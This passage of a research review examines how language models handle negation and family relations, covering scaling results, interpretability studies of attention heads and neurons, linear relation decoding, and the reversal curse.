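The three rows show inverse, U-shaped and positive scaling. Each figure is based on 100 questions, so the standard error is about five percentage points, and the main changes for GPT-3 are probably real. Some of the other scaling labels are doubtful. For example, the three sizes of AI21's Jurassic model scored 49%, 53% and 51% with worked examples. The paper classes this as positive scaling, but it could just as well be flat.

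Zhang and colleagues also chose the 100 questions to make the trends steeper, taking them from groups in which larger models clearly did better on the plain versions. They say that a steeper rise on the plain questions produces a steeper fall on the negated ones. Questions negated with a prefix such as "un-", or by changing "can" to "cannot", showed no clear inverse scaling. Hasan and colleagues later found that models similarly did better with "incorrect" than with "not correct".

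The U-shape in OpenAI's further-trained series is weak evidence about size. With the bare question, the first four models scored 61%, 53%, 48% and 31%. Scores then rose to 56% with davinci-v2 and 71% with davinci-v3, but these are later versions of the largest model, so better training probably explains much of the improvement.

A small training experiment by Zhang and colleagues supports this reading. They fine-tuned several sizes of GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, on review sentences followed by "This does suggest it is good" (or "bad") or a negated version. After one pass through the data, scores on negated examples fell with model size when 0.01% of the training examples contained a negation, fell and then rose at 0.1%, and rose at 1%. Training for three passes had a similar effect to adding more negations. The models were small and the sentences repetitive, but the same range of sizes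 produced all three patterns, so the training data must have determined whether scores rose or fell with size.

### Wrong words and wrong inferences

Truong, Baldwin and colleagues (2023) reported in *Language models are not naysayers* that larger models were less sensitive to negation. They gave models 3,360 unfinished statements such as "Ibuprofen isn't a kind of" and listed the words that would make each one false, such as "painkiller" and "medicine". They measured error as the share of probability among a model's top predictions that fell on the listed words. Within GPT-Neo, a family of open models, error was lowest in the smallest version, which had 125 million weights. The error was 8.3% for the related model GPT-J (six billion weights), 17.2% for GPT-3 (175 billion), and 19.5% for InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions.

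This measure has the same weakness as the NeQA score. A model that hasn't learned what ibuprofen is will rarely answer "painkiller", with or without the "isn't", so it gets credit for avoiding the error. Comparing each error with how often the model gives the same answer to the affirmative statement would have distinguished missing knowledge from sensitivity to negation. We can safely conclude only that the larger models learned more facts without gaining enough ability to suppress them when a statement is negated.

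Truong and colleagues also tested whether models could tell if one sentence followed from another. Size made almost no difference among the GPT-Neo models, and many of their scores were below chance. InstructGPT, however, outscored GPT-3 by 18 to 37 percentage points on four of the five tests. On the fifth, which included items such as whether "The man does not own a dog" implies "The man does not own a mammal", InstructGPT scored 47%, slightly below the 50% expected from guessing. Truong and colleagues suspect that it had learned that owning a dog implies owning an animal and wrongly applied this to the negated sentences.

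They conclude that instruction tuning (fine-tuning a model to follow instructions) matters much more than size. The comparison with InstructGPT supports this, although OpenAI had not disclosed the training data, which may have included similar tests. Their other example is weaker. They write that FLAN-T5-XXL, an instruction-tuned Google model about one sixteenth the size of GPT-3, did better than GPT-3 on most of the inference tests, but in their printed scores it did so on only two of the five. They also warn that their findings might not hold for newer models, because ChatGPT had done well on the few difficult items they tried.

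### Gemma 3 at three sizes

The paired questions of Yoon and colleagues avoid the main problem with NeQA. The answer change rate counts only questions that a model first answered correctly, so it measures something close to n in the formula, without mixing in q. Google's Gemma 3 provides the best comparison by size, since the three versions belong to one family. Their average answer change rate rose with size, from 39.1% to 47.4% to 62.6%.

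| Source of questions | 4B | 12B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA (facts) | 40.8% | 58.1% | 68.2% |
| RippleEdits (facts) | 14.1% | 31.1% | 44.8% |
| PhantomWiki (invented people) | 66.4% | 50.4% | 70.1% |
| SynthWorlds (invented worlds) | 35.0% | 42.3% | 42.9% |
| GQA (images) | 46.3% | 58.3% | 77.5% |
| PTR (images) | 31.8% | 44.4% | 72.5% |

The rate rose at both steps in five of the six sources, though on SynthWorlds the rise at the second step was very small. This is good evidence that larger models in this family reject the original answer more often, but even the largest repeated it in many cases.

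Each of the three versions was scored only on the questions it had answered correctly, so the sets of questions differed somewhat. The larger versions were scored on more questions, some of which they may have answered with little confidence, and models change uncertain answers more readily. But a larger model is probably more confident about the easy questions, which would make it repeat its answers more often. Scoring all three versions on the questions they all answered correctly would remove most of the uncertainty in this comparison.

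### Forty-seven models in Korean

In *Thunder-KoNUBench*, Jung, So and colleagues (2026) tested many more models on a Korean version of the four-option test, in which a model must choose a sentence's logical negation over a local negation, a contradiction and a paraphrase. Ten people averaged 97.6% on samples of 50 questions.

The researchers used two formats to score the models they could run themselves. In the letter format, the model received all four options together and chose A, B, C or D. In the sentence format, it received each option separately, and its answer was the sentence to which it gave the highest probability, adjusted for length. The table shows results for Alibaba's Qwen3 with no worked examples in the prompt. "Base" means a model before instruction tuning.

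| Size | Base, letters | Base, sentences | Tuned, letters | Tuned, sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 51.6% | 41.4% | 64.6% | 39.1% |
| 1.7B | 64.7% | 64.9% | 76.1% | 54.8% |
| 4B | 82.2% | 67.8% | 80.5% | 47.7% |
| 8B | 85.5% | 60.5% | 74.8% | 47.7% |
| 14B | 88.6% | 65.8% | 90.6% | 47.9% |
| 32B | not tested | not tested | 94.2% | 57.6% |

Jung and colleagues conclude that larger models in a family tend to do better in both formats. The letter scores support this well, but the sentence scores support it less, since the tuned 32B model scored only about three points higher than the 1.7B one. Across families, progress slowed or reversed between about 8 and 12 billion weights. Jung and colleagues suggest that models of this size are in a transitional phase and need more training on negation, but they did not test the idea.

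Instruction tuning usually raised letter scores, but it often lowered sentence scores in models that were not developed for Korean, such as the 14B Qwen3. Jung and colleagues think that tuning gets models used to lettered questions, mostly in languages with more training data. However, the tuned version of Mistral 7B, from a French company, did better than the base version in both formats.

Jung and colleagues contrast their results with those of Truong and colleagues, but both can be true because the tests differ. The Korean prompt explains what a full negation is and asks for one, while the earlier test required a model to avoid a strongly associated word without any such explanation.

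### Why size is hard to isolate

Model families differ in much more than size. The Korean model A.X-4.0 Light, with 7.2 billion weights, scored 85.0% in the letter format, ahead of the tuned Llama 3.1 70B at 81.0%. Training on more Korean text is a likely reason. On Yoon and colleagues' English pairs, OLMo 3 7B changed its answer far more often than the slightly larger Llama 3.1 8B. Developers often keep the sizes of commercial models secret, so results from those models are little help in judging the effect of size.

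McKenzie and colleagues warn that comparing model families by training compute can also mislead, because developers divide compute differently between more weights and more text. Comparisons within a family are better, but they isolate the effect of size only if every version had the same training data and tuning.

There are fewer comparisons of this kind for kinship. In the Gemma 3 table, the 12B model did worse than the 4B model only on PhantomWiki, the source with family relations. But PhantomWiki only partly tests kinship, and the answer change rate measures whether a model rejects a relative, not whether it can work out who the relative is.

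Studies using the sibling and friend puzzles mostly compared models with different training. On the friends puzzle, the 70B Llama trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning did much better than the 8B version, which suggests that size helps. But two models of the same size built from Qwen 2.5 got very different scores, which shows how much training matters. Pashby's models also came from different families or differed in more than size.

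A cleaner test would compare several sizes of one model on family problems, with the same training data, tuning and number of tokens for reasoning. It would also need to count wrong answers separately from unfinished or badly formatted ones, because a larger model might score higher simply by following the answer format more often.

### Recognising a negation and acting on it

Larger models are most clearly better at recognising a negation when the task asks for one. In the letter format of the Korean test, the smallest base version of Qwen3 chose the paraphrase, the answer that most suggests a model ignored the negation, on about 13% of all questions. The 14B version did so on fewer than 1%. For the base versions of Llama 3.1, the figure fell from about 16% at 8B to 3% at 70B. In most of their remaining mistakes, these larger models chose a local negation, so they mainly got the scope wrong.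 Some commercial models make almost no mistakes of either kind on this test. Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, scored 98.1%, about the same as people.

There is less evidence that size alone makes models act on a negation when answering a question. Jung and colleagues also negated 1,404 Korean yes-or-no questions about short passages. The 7.2B version of A.X-4.0 answered 93.0% of the plain questions and 74.9% of the negated ones correctly. A version with ten times as many weights scored 94.7% and 77.6%. Under the simplified formula, n would have risen only from about 0.79 to 0.81. Tuned Llama 3.1 improved more, from 48.1% on negated questions at 8B to 63.5% at 70B, but the smaller version was also close to guessing on the plain questions. The 70B version answered 89.7% of the plain questions correctly, so it understood the passages but scored 26 points lower when the question contained a negation.

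## What happens inside models that process negation and relations

Test scores alone can't show whether the negation in those Korean questions had no effect on the 70B Llama or had an effect that something else outweighed. With open models, researchers can record every number a model computes between question and answer, and change some to see whether the answer changes.

### Attention heads, MLP layers and patching

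Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks built from a stack of similar layers. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, has 32 layers. A transformer keeps a vector (a long list of numbers) for each token in the text, and each layer adds another vector to it.

Each layer has attention heads and a feed-forward part, or MLP (multilayer perceptron). The attention heads move information between positions. For each token, a head assigns that token and the earlier ones weights that add up to 100%, then copies in information from their positions in proportion to those weights. The MLP then applies thousands of neurons, units that respond to patterns in a position's vector and add to it. It processes each position separately, so "not" can affect the answer only if attention heads carry its influence to other positions.

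The model predicts the next token from the vector at the last position of the prompt, which is a sum:

final vector = starting vector + attention outputs of all layers + MLP outputs of all layers

The model converts this vector into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The difference between two tokens' logits is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. Researchers can use the logit lens to convert a single component's output into scores and see which words' scores it raises. The result is only approximate, since later layers may transform the output.

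Researchers often use activation patching to test whether a component matters. For example, they run the model on "What is the capital of Spain?" and save the output of one attention head. Then they run it on "What is not the capital of Spain?" and replace that head's output with the saved one. If the answer changes from "Paris" to "Madrid", the head carried part of the effect of "not". They can also use ablation, which switches a component off. Damage to almost any part of a network can change its answers, so good experiments include the same procedure on randomly chosen components for comparison.

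### The right shift, but the wrong answer

Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, applied these methods to six open models with roughly seven billion weights each, none instruction-tuned. They wrote 162 questions in four wordings each, giving 648 pairs of negated and plain prompts. A typical negated prompt is "An animal that is not an amphibian is a", where the model should give "dog" a higher score than "frog". The plain version replaces "not" with "indeed", which makes "frog" the right answer.

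The table also shows how often "not" shifted the balance between the two answers in the right direction, and the effect of disabling attention in the later layers.

| Model | Plain prompts right | Negated prompts right | Shifted the right way | Negated, late attention disabled | Disabled from layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 95.2% | 50.5% | 97.4% | 67.8% | 17 of 32 |
| Qwen2.5 | 93.5% | 57.6% | 96.0% | 65.4% | 23 of 28 |
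| Qwen3 | 91.8% | 55.7% | 95.2% | 64.2% | 28 of 36 |
| Gemma 2 | 96.5% | 49.7% | 97.5% | 66.1% | 27 of 42 |
| Mistral v0.1 | 96.3% | 45.2% | 95.1% | 65.9% | 18 of 32 |
| OLMo 2 | 96.3% | 54.0% | 97.8% | 68.7% | 21 of 32 |

Negation can shift a model's probabilities in the right direction but by too little to change its answer. Suppose "frog" is 20 times as probable as "dog" after the plain prompt and twice as probable after the negated one. The "not" has reduced the ratio, but the model still answers "frog". Zhou and colleagues conclude that the models have a working mechanism for negation and that something else overshadows it.

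The shifts alone don't prove this, because the balance would also move towards "dog" if "not" merely weakened the association between "amphibian" and "frog", as an irrelevant word might. The ablation is better evidence. Zhou and colleagues let the last token attend only to itself and to the first token, a marker with no meaning of its own. Heads already put 64% to 80% of their attention on these two positions, so the restriction should disturb the model less than deleting the heads would. Applying it from a middle or late layer onwards raised accuracy on negated prompts by 8 to 21 percentage points and had little effect on plain ones. If "not" had only confused the model, we would not expect accuracy to improve when half of the attention layers were disabled in this way.

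The researchers call the heads responsible shortcut heads, because they promote words associated with "amphibian" regardless of the rest of the sentence. With these heads disabled, the models still got about a third of the negated prompts wrong. The reported improvement is slightly inflated, since the table gives results for each model's best starting layer, which was chosen on the same prompts. Some of the original errors came from the scoring. When the researchers averaged over several acceptable answers instead of using one, accuracy on negated prompts was between 52.8% and 64.2% without disabling any heads.

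To test whether the models' accuracy of about 50% came from guessing, Zhou and colleagues examined versions of OLMo 2 saved during training. Accuracy on negated prompts plunged early on, then recovered and levelled off. Guessing would not produce a plunge, so the model must have been favouring the wrong answer at that stage. The curve resembles the U-shape that Wei and colleagues found as models grew. McKenzie and colleagues' explanation that models learn which words go together before they learn to apply "not" would fit it too. But Zhou and colleagues measured only these versions' outputs, so they are inferring that the shortcut heads formed early.

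### From "not" to "solid"

Zhou and colleagues also traced the part of the computation that handles negation correctly, mainly in Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. In the early layers, attention heads carry information about "not" to the phrase it negates. By layer 4 of Llama, a simple classifier could tell almost perfectly from the vector at "amphibian" whether the sentence contained "not". This shows that the information reaches that position, but not that the model uses it.

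Ablation identified where the model uses the negation. Disabling attention around layer 14 sharply reduced accuracy on negated prompts, while disabling it around layer 17 raised accuracy, because the shortcut heads are there.

Zhou and colleagues considered two possibilities for what the useful heads contribute. Under suppression, the model would promote animals in general and then suppress amphibians. Under construction, it would build a representation of "not an amphibian" and use that to promote suitable animals. The logit lens showed some examples of construction. The attention outputs favoured "solid" for "not a gas", "America" for "not in Asia", and "inland" for "not located near the ocean". Later MLP layers turned these concepts into answers. For a prompt about operating systems that are not open source, one component in layer 21 promoted "Windows" and ".exe".

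To count such cases, the researchers had another language model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, examine the ten words that attention promoted most in each of nine middle layers. For more than 80% of prompts, it found at least one word related to "not Y", where Y is the negated phrase. For just over 30% of prompts, it found words related to Y among those that attention suppressed most. Zhou and colleagues conclude that models use both methods and that construction is more important.

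The comparison is probably biased towards construction, because a prompt counted if any one of up to 90 words qualified, and far more words fit "not in Asia" than "in Asia". Running the same count on the plain prompts would show how often such words appear anyway. The individual examples are still hard to dismiss, since simple association with "ocean" would bring up "beach" or "sea" more readily than "inland".

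### Suppressing "Madrid"

Yoon and colleagues used their paired questions to study four instruction-tuned models, chiefly Gemma 3 12B. They began with cases where the model had successfully changed its answer in response to negation. For each patch, they measured how far it returned the model's relative preference for the new and original answers to its level for the question without negation. A score of 0% means the patch didn't shift this preference, and 100% means it completely reversed the effect of negation on it.

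The influence of "not" again reached the end of the prompt indirectly, through the words that specify the kind of answer, such as "the capital of". Patching the path from "not" to those words had its largest effect, 15.1%, in layers 8 to 11. Patching the path from those words to the end of the prompt had its largest effect, 21.9%, in layers 22 to 25. The effect of patching the direct path never exceeded 1.3%.

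Negation changed the vector at the end of the prompt in much the same direction whatever the question was about. Yoon and colleagues averaged these changes and subtracted the average from the vector at layer 24. Gemma 3 12B then returned to its original answer in 41.8% of cases, compared with 4.6% when they subtracted nothing. At the same layer, the figure rose only from 1.1% to 11.6% in Qwen3.5 9B and did not change in Llama 3.1 8B. Layer 24 was not the most responsive layer in Qwen or Llama, but the evidence for a single "negation signal" is strongest in Gemma.

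In Gemma's later layers, the signal has three effects. Some heads that normally retrieve the answer attend less to "Spain", so they promote "Madrid" less. Other heads promote words related to the category, such as "color", "colour" and "pigment" when the question is about a colour. A small group of MLP neurons promotes a particular member of the category, such as "Paris". Resetting five heads and 256 neurons to their values for the plain question restored the original answer in 56.3% of cases. This patch moved the balance by 35.2%, compared with 2.2% for random components.

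These neurons tend to promote the same candidates even when the original answer differs. That would explain why the models give certain answers so often, and why they fail more often when one of those is the answer to avoid.

The neurons also suppress answers more than their description suggests. Doubling the changes that negation caused in them made the original answer nearly 4,000 times less probable on average. The alternative also became less probable, by a factor of about three, but it overtook the original answer because its probability fell far less.

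### When the correction is too weak

Yoon and colleagues found the same changes, but weaker, when a model repeated its original answer. The clearest example is head 13 in layer 31 of Gemma 3 12B, which helps retrieve the original answer. For questions about facts, the table shows the share of this head's attention that went to the words identifying that answer, such as "Spain".

| Outcome | Plain question | Negated question |
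|---|---|---|
| The model changed its answer | 36.3% | 8.6% |
| The model repeated its answer | 38.1% | 17.2% |

On the 150 questions where Gemma's success depended on the negation cue, the head's attention fell to 8.5% when Gemma succeeded and to 16.2% when it failed, so the difference is not due to some questions being harder.

The head is a good indicator of failure but probably not an important cause of it. Restoring only what it had drawn from the answer-related words moved the balance by 0.8%. In 606 cases where Gemma had repeated itself, removing what five such heads drew from those words still left the model repeating its answer 94.9% of the time. Doubling the changes in the 256 neurons cut repetition to 58.6%, and doing both still left it at 57.6%. The results for the other three models were similar, at 54.3% to 66.7%.

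Yoon and colleagues found that the heads they examined gave the original answer no more support when models failed than when they succeeded, and in Gemma 3 4B the heads gave it less. Stronger support in the failures would have helped explain why models repeat themselves more often when they are confident. That support may instead come from other heads or from the MLP layers. The training method they then developed demands a larger correction when the model is more confident, so it relies on a correlation that they have not yet explained.

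### Construction or suppression?

Zhou and colleagues emphasize construction and attribute failures to a separate shortcut, while Yoon and colleagues emphasize suppression of the original answer and argue that models fail because the negation mechanism itself is too weak.

The prompts could explain much of this. "Not a gas" leaves solids and liquids, for which English has common words, so a model can represent what remains as a positive idea. "Not the capital of Spain" leaves every other city in the world, and no single word covers them. But the question strongly suggests one specific answer, Madrid, which the model can suppress. Mayo and colleagues found a similar contrast in people, who could replace "not tidy" with "messy" but had no such substitute for "not romantic". If this explanation is right, Zhou and colleagues' existing data should show more construction for prompts where the negated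 phrase has a ready opposite.

Besides using different prompts, Zhou and colleagues studied models before instruction tuning, while Yoon and colleagues studied them after it. Their methods also differed. Looking at which words a component makes more likely tends to reveal new ideas such as "solid", while comparing a component's behaviour with and without "not" tends to reveal what the model suppresses. Only an experiment that applied both methods to both kinds of prompt in the same model could separate the effects of these differences.

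The two teams' findings also overlap a good deal. Both found that "not" first influences nearby words and that its influence reaches the end of the prompt in the middle layers. Their results point to similar layers in Llama 3.1 8B, the only model both teams studied. Zhou and colleagues found the most useful attention around layer 14, and subtracting Yoon and colleagues' negation signal was most effective at layer 13.

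The two studies' accounts of failure may also be compatible. The heads that retrieve "Madrid" do so because the prompt contains "Spain" and "capital", and Zhou and colleagues describe a shortcut in much the same way. A shortcut head could be an ordinary retrieval head that the negation has not suppressed enough. Neither study tests this, because one disabled all the attention in the later layers at once and the other identified a few heads in different models.

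On either account, the models in these studies had an ability that something else overrode, at least on many of the questions they got wrong. Both studies examined the inside of models just before they answered, and the largest model examined this way was Gemma 3 12B. The results do not show what happens inside a much larger model, or one that reasons in writing first.

### A small case: GPT-2

In *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2*, Al Mofael, Kuhn and colleagues (2026) looked for negation heads in GPT-2 Small, a much older model with 12 layers. They built 12,000 pairs of affirmative and negated sentences and focused on those about abilities, such as "can jump" and "cannot jump". Patching pointed to a few heads in layers 4 to 6, especially head 11 in layer 5 and head 4 in layer 4. Disabling randomly chosen heads had almost no effect.

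It is less clear what these heads do. The researchers scored each pair by comparing the probability of the same word after the two sentences:

score = log P(word | affirmative sentence) − log P(word | negated sentence)

The paper treats a positive score as a failure. But if a word correctly completes the affirmative sentence, as "Paris" does for "The capital of France is", a model that understood "not" should give it a higher probability there than in the negated sentence, which produces a positive score. GPT-2 had a positive score on every sentence about capitals, which the paper reports as a 100% failure rate.

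Disabling the heads raised the score on the researchers' own sentences. On an outside set of 360 pairs, which were more natural, it lowered the score slightly, from 0.762 to 0.755. Al Mofael and colleagues suggest that the heads play a different role in natural text. The safer conclusion is that the heads affect how GPT-2 responds to the sentences in the main test, since the study does not establish that they are a general circuit for negation.

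### Reading a relation out with a linear map

Research on relations has mostly asked how a model gets from one thing to another that it has learned to associate with it, such as from a musician to an instrument. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, found that a simple formula can often stand in for the many layers of computation in between. Let s be the vector for "Miles Davis" in a middle layer, and o the final vector from which the model predicts "trumpet". Then, for the relation "plays the instrument":

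o ≈ βWs + b

W is a matrix, b is a vector, and β is a number that corrects for W's tendency to underestimate changes. All three stay the same when "Cat Stevens" replaces "Miles Davis", and the formula should then give "guitar". To get W, the researchers took eight examples of the relation, calculated how small changes in s would alter o in the model itself, and averaged the results. They did not train W to produce the right answers.

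They tested the formula on 47 relations, mainly in GPT-J, an open model with six billion weights, using only facts that the model knew. For almost half the relations, the formula predicted the same first token as the full model more than 60% of the time. For the capitals of countries, it did so about 85% of the time. They also used the formula in reverse, solving it for the change in s that should turn "trumpet" into "guitar". When they added that change to the vector for Miles Davis, GPT-J wrote that he plays the guitar. So the formula captures something that the model uses, not just a pattern in its vectors.

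The formula failed for other relations. GPT-J correctly named the chief executives of 69 companies, but no linear method matched its answers more than 6% of the time. The worst results were for relations whose answers are names of people or companies. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that there are too many possible names for the model to encode them linearly in a single layer.

That is a problem for kinship relations, where the answers are nearly always people's names. The only family relations among the 47 are "mother" and "father", with about a thousand well-known people for each. *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with OLMo 3 7B. The formula matched the model's answer for 87.5% of capitals and 7.5% of fathers. Unlike Hernandez and colleagues' experiment, this one included people whose fathers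 the model did not know, so in some cases the formula had to reproduce a wrong guess. Part of the gap may therefore reflect the model's missing knowledge.

Rohweder and colleagues argue that the linear formula's success depends more on what the model already associates with the subject than on the relation. They measured these associations with the prompt "is known for", which mentions no relation. The more strongly the model associated a subject with the answer, the better the formula performed, with a rank correlation of 0.74 across 28 relations. A country's vector, for example, already contains a good deal about its capital, so the formula only has to read it out. Few people are known for who their father is, but the formula did even worse on "father" and "mother" than this account predicts, by 38 and 30 percentage points. Rohweder and colleagues attribute this to the number of possible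 answers, since almost every person in the data has a different father.

### Where linear accounts fall short

Even when the formula works, it may not represent the relation it is named after. In *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025) applied each relation's map to the subjects of all the other relations. Many maps worked on relations they had not been made for, some more than 70% of the time. For instance, the map from a capital city to its country overlaps with the map from a dish to its country of origin. The researchers conclude that the maps extract broad properties, such as "country" or "gender", and carry over only to relations with a similar meaning, which falls short of a general grasp of how two things are related.

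McCoy, Webb and Leshinskaya (2025), in *Non-linear relational composition in large language models*, examined why linear maps generalise imperfectly. Here composition means combining a thing with a relation to retrieve an attribute, not chaining two relations as in "parent's sister". They found that the maps generalised better for combinations that the model retrieved accurately, and better when the entities involved were similar in meaning. The second finding is the stronger evidence against a linear account, because a relation that was one fixed operation would work equally well on any entity, as "add six" does for any number. McCoy and colleagues point out that people's understanding of adjectives is also non-linear in this sense, so the result does not show that models are defective.

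These studies concern facts that a model memorised in training. Family puzzles state their facts in the prompt, so the model has to track who is related to whom as it reads. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) examines a more similar situation, using short generated texts that describe several entities, each with several attributes, such as where something was manufactured. In Llama 3 8B Instruct and other models, a linear method could recover which entity and relation an attribute belonged to, so the models keep some record of relations in the text they have just processed. However, each attribute in these texts belongs to only one entity and one relation, while a girl in a family puzzle is a sister to several people.

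### Almost nothing on "sibling"

None of these studies shows how a model represents "sibling". *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (2026) covers relations between words, such as opposites and synonyms, not relations between people. The results for "mother" and "father" are a poor substitute because these relations, unlike "sibling", run in only one direction and give a single answer.

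A language model is unlikely to represent "sibling" with a single linear map. If the map took Ann to her brother Tom, it would also have to take Tom to Ann. If they had a sister, Eve, it would have to take Ann to both Tom and Eve, although its output leads to only one most probable token. It would also have to avoid returning Ann herself. Counting siblings requires a further step that no such map performs.

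Researchers could apply patching to the Alice puzzle, as they have to negation. Models that fail the puzzle can usually say how many girls there are in total, which is also the puzzle's answer. Researchers could save a model's activations from the question about girls, paste them one at a time into the question about sisters, and see which ones make the model count Alice. They could then check whether, when the model leaves her out, the same components are inactive or are active but too weak, as Yoon and colleagues found for "not". Nobody appears to have published such an experiment.

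## Theories of why the failures arise, and experiments that test them

Looking inside a trained model can show that its correction for "not" is too weak, but not why training left it weak. Researchers have proposed three main causes for the failures with negation and relations: the training text, the left-to-right direction in which models learn it, and the structure of the transformer.

### What people write after "not"

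Gubelmann and Handschuh pointed out that a model learns to predict what people write, whether or not it is true. Hardly anyone writes "A robin is not a tree", but someone may well write "A robin is not a bird you often see at sea". So even a model that predicted such text perfectly might rank "bird" above "tree" after "A robin is not a".

A made-up example shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose the training text has 1,000 sentences that pair "a robin is" with "bird", ten of which contain "not", and two that pair it with "tree", one of which contains "not". By Bayes' rule, "bird" is then ten times as probable as "tree" after "not":

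(1,000 / 2) × (1% / 50%) = 10

The first factor is how much more often the text pairs robins with birds than with trees. The second is how often "not" appears in the bird pairings relative to the tree pairings. Without "not", "bird" is 990 times as probable as "tree". Negation cuts that ratio by a factor of 99, which still leaves "bird" 10 times as probable. Zhou and colleagues found a similar pattern in real models, where "not" nearly always shifted the probabilities in the right direction but changed the answer only about half the time.

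A sentence and its negation also tend to appear in similar contexts. "The soup was hot" and "The soup was not hot" both appear in restaurant reviews near the same words, so telling them apart does little to help a model predict most of the text that follows. This may slow learning, but a simple classifier could still detect negation almost perfectly in Llama's early layers.

The word "not" is common. The Brown Corpus, a collection of about a million words of American English printed in 1961, contains it about 4,600 times, or once every 220 words, without counting contractions such as "don't". At that rate, a billion words would contain about 4.5 million examples. But researchers test a rare kind of negation, which rejects an obviously true answer or an absurd one.

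This account would explain why BERT handled natural negations far better than pointless ones, as Ettinger suspected. The best evidence for it is Zhang and colleagues' GPT-2 experiment, in which adding negated examples to the training data reversed the trend with model size.

But this account cannot explain all the failures. Kassner and Schütze's model generalised poorly even when trained on equal numbers of positive and negative statements. Models also repeat answers that they could not have memorised. If stored associations were the main problem, models should repeat fewer answers about invented worlds than about real facts. But Gemma 3 27B repeated 57.1% of its correct answers on the invented worlds of SynthWorlds and 31.8% on the real facts of PopQA. It repeated 29.9% on PhantomWiki's invented people, so the evidence is mixed.

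A broader version of the account attributes the failures to a general tendency to complete familiar patterns. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* argues that models have difficulty suppressing habitual responses partly because they are trained to predict the next token. This could explain failures on questions about invented people, since a question containing "not" still looks much like an ordinary question. The broader version is also harder to test, because almost any wrong answer resembles some familiar pattern.

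### A fact learned in one direction

Text also presents facts in a particular order. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) reported that a model trained on "A is B" often cannot answer a question that mentions B and asks for A. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts, for example that Daphne Barrington directed "A Journey Through Time". Thirty facts always appeared with the name first and another thirty always with the description first, each fact in 30 wordings. A further set appeared in both orders, which gave the model a chance to learn that such statements are reversible.

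When the question followed the order used in training, the largest GPT-3 answered correctly 96.7% of the time for facts that began with the description and 50.0% for facts that began with the name. When the question reversed the order, it scored 0.1% and 0.0%, respectively. After training on facts that began with the name, models of all four sizes, from 350 million to 175 billion weights, gave the right name no higher probability than a random one when given the description.

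In a second experiment, on real families, Berglund and colleagues asked GPT-4 for the parents of 1,000 celebrities. It answered correctly 79% of the time, which produced 1,573 parent-child pairs. They then gave it each parent's name and asked for a child. It named the celebrity at least once in ten attempts for only 33% of the pairs. The comparable figure in the other direction is 100%, because the test included only pairs for which GPT-4 had already named the parent. For example, GPT-4 named Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name Pfeiffer's son.

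This is weaker evidence than the first experiment, because nobody outside OpenAI knows what text GPT-4 was trained on. Its developers may also have trained it to avoid revealing personal information. That cannot be the full explanation, since Llama models without such training were also much better at naming the parent than the child. But the parents are far less famous than their children, so their names appear less often in the training data in any order.

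The failure nearly disappears when the fact is in the prompt. Given three worked examples and the statement "A is B", the four GPT-3 models scored between 96.7% and 100% on the reverse question. They could therefore reverse a statement they had just read, but they had not stored what they learned in training in a form they could retrieve from either A or B.

### Word order and the relation word

"Tom's mother is Mary" and "Mary's son is Tom" differ in the order of the names and in the relation they mention. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested these differences separately in *Mitigating Reversal Curse in Large Language Models via Semantic-aware Permutation Training*. They trained four copies of a seven-billion-parameter Llama on 1,513 celebrity families, each with a different sentence pattern, and asked all four the same questions. In the table, A is the child and B is the parent.

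| Training sentence | "Who is A's father/mother?" | "Whose child is A?" | "B is whose father/mother?" | "Who is B's child?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's father/mother is B | 99.7% | 92.5% | 2.4% | 6.2% |
| A is B's child | 79.4% | 98.6% | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| B is A's father/mother | 6.5% | 2.3% | 98.7% | 98.6% |
| B's child is A | 1.3% | 0.9% | 99.3% | 99.3% |

The models did well whenever the question gave the name that had come first in training, whichever relation word it used. The one noticeable dip, to 79.4%, can be explained by ambiguity, since "A is B's child" does not reveal whether B is the father or the mother. The models had evidently learned how "child" relates to "father" and "mother", but they could not recall the earlier name when given the later one. Worked examples of reasoning in reverse hardly helped, as one would expect, since a model cannot reason from a fact it has failed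 to recall.

### Why the reverse link does not form

A model trained on "Tom's mother is Mary" has to predict "Mary" after "Tom", but never "Tom" after "Mary". Berglund and colleagues suggest that each update therefore adds information about Mary to the model's representation of Tom, but not the other way around. They call the update "myopic" because it is computed only to improve the current prediction.

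Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics*, worked this out mathematically for simplified models. In the simplest case, the model is a table of weights with one row for each current token and one column for each possible next token. A larger weight makes that next token more probable. Training on token i followed by token j changes the weight in row i and column k in proportion to

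1 − p(k | i) if k = j, and −p(k | i) otherwise,

where p(k | i) is the probability the model currently gives to k after i. If i is "Tom" and j is "Mary", the weight from "Tom" to "Mary" rises and the others in Tom's row fall. Mary's row does not change at all, so the model has learned nothing about what follows "Mary".

Real models do not keep a separate row for each token, so learning about one token can affect another. Zhu and colleagues proved that the reverse link stays weak in a model whose token vectors are nearly perpendicular, even after training on many other pairs in both orders. By the same reasoning, training on "A leads to B" and, separately, on "B leads to C" does not strengthen the link from A to C, so the model has to write down B before it can reach C.

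### Training that supplies the other direction

Changing the direction of training helps, as we would expect if direction is the cause. In *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023), GLM, a model trained to fill in blanks, reached about 80% on a reversal task on which Llama scored 0%. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained a model left to right as usual, but on two copies of every text, one forwards and one backwards. On an artificial task with made-up names, accuracy on reversed questions rose from 0% to 100%.

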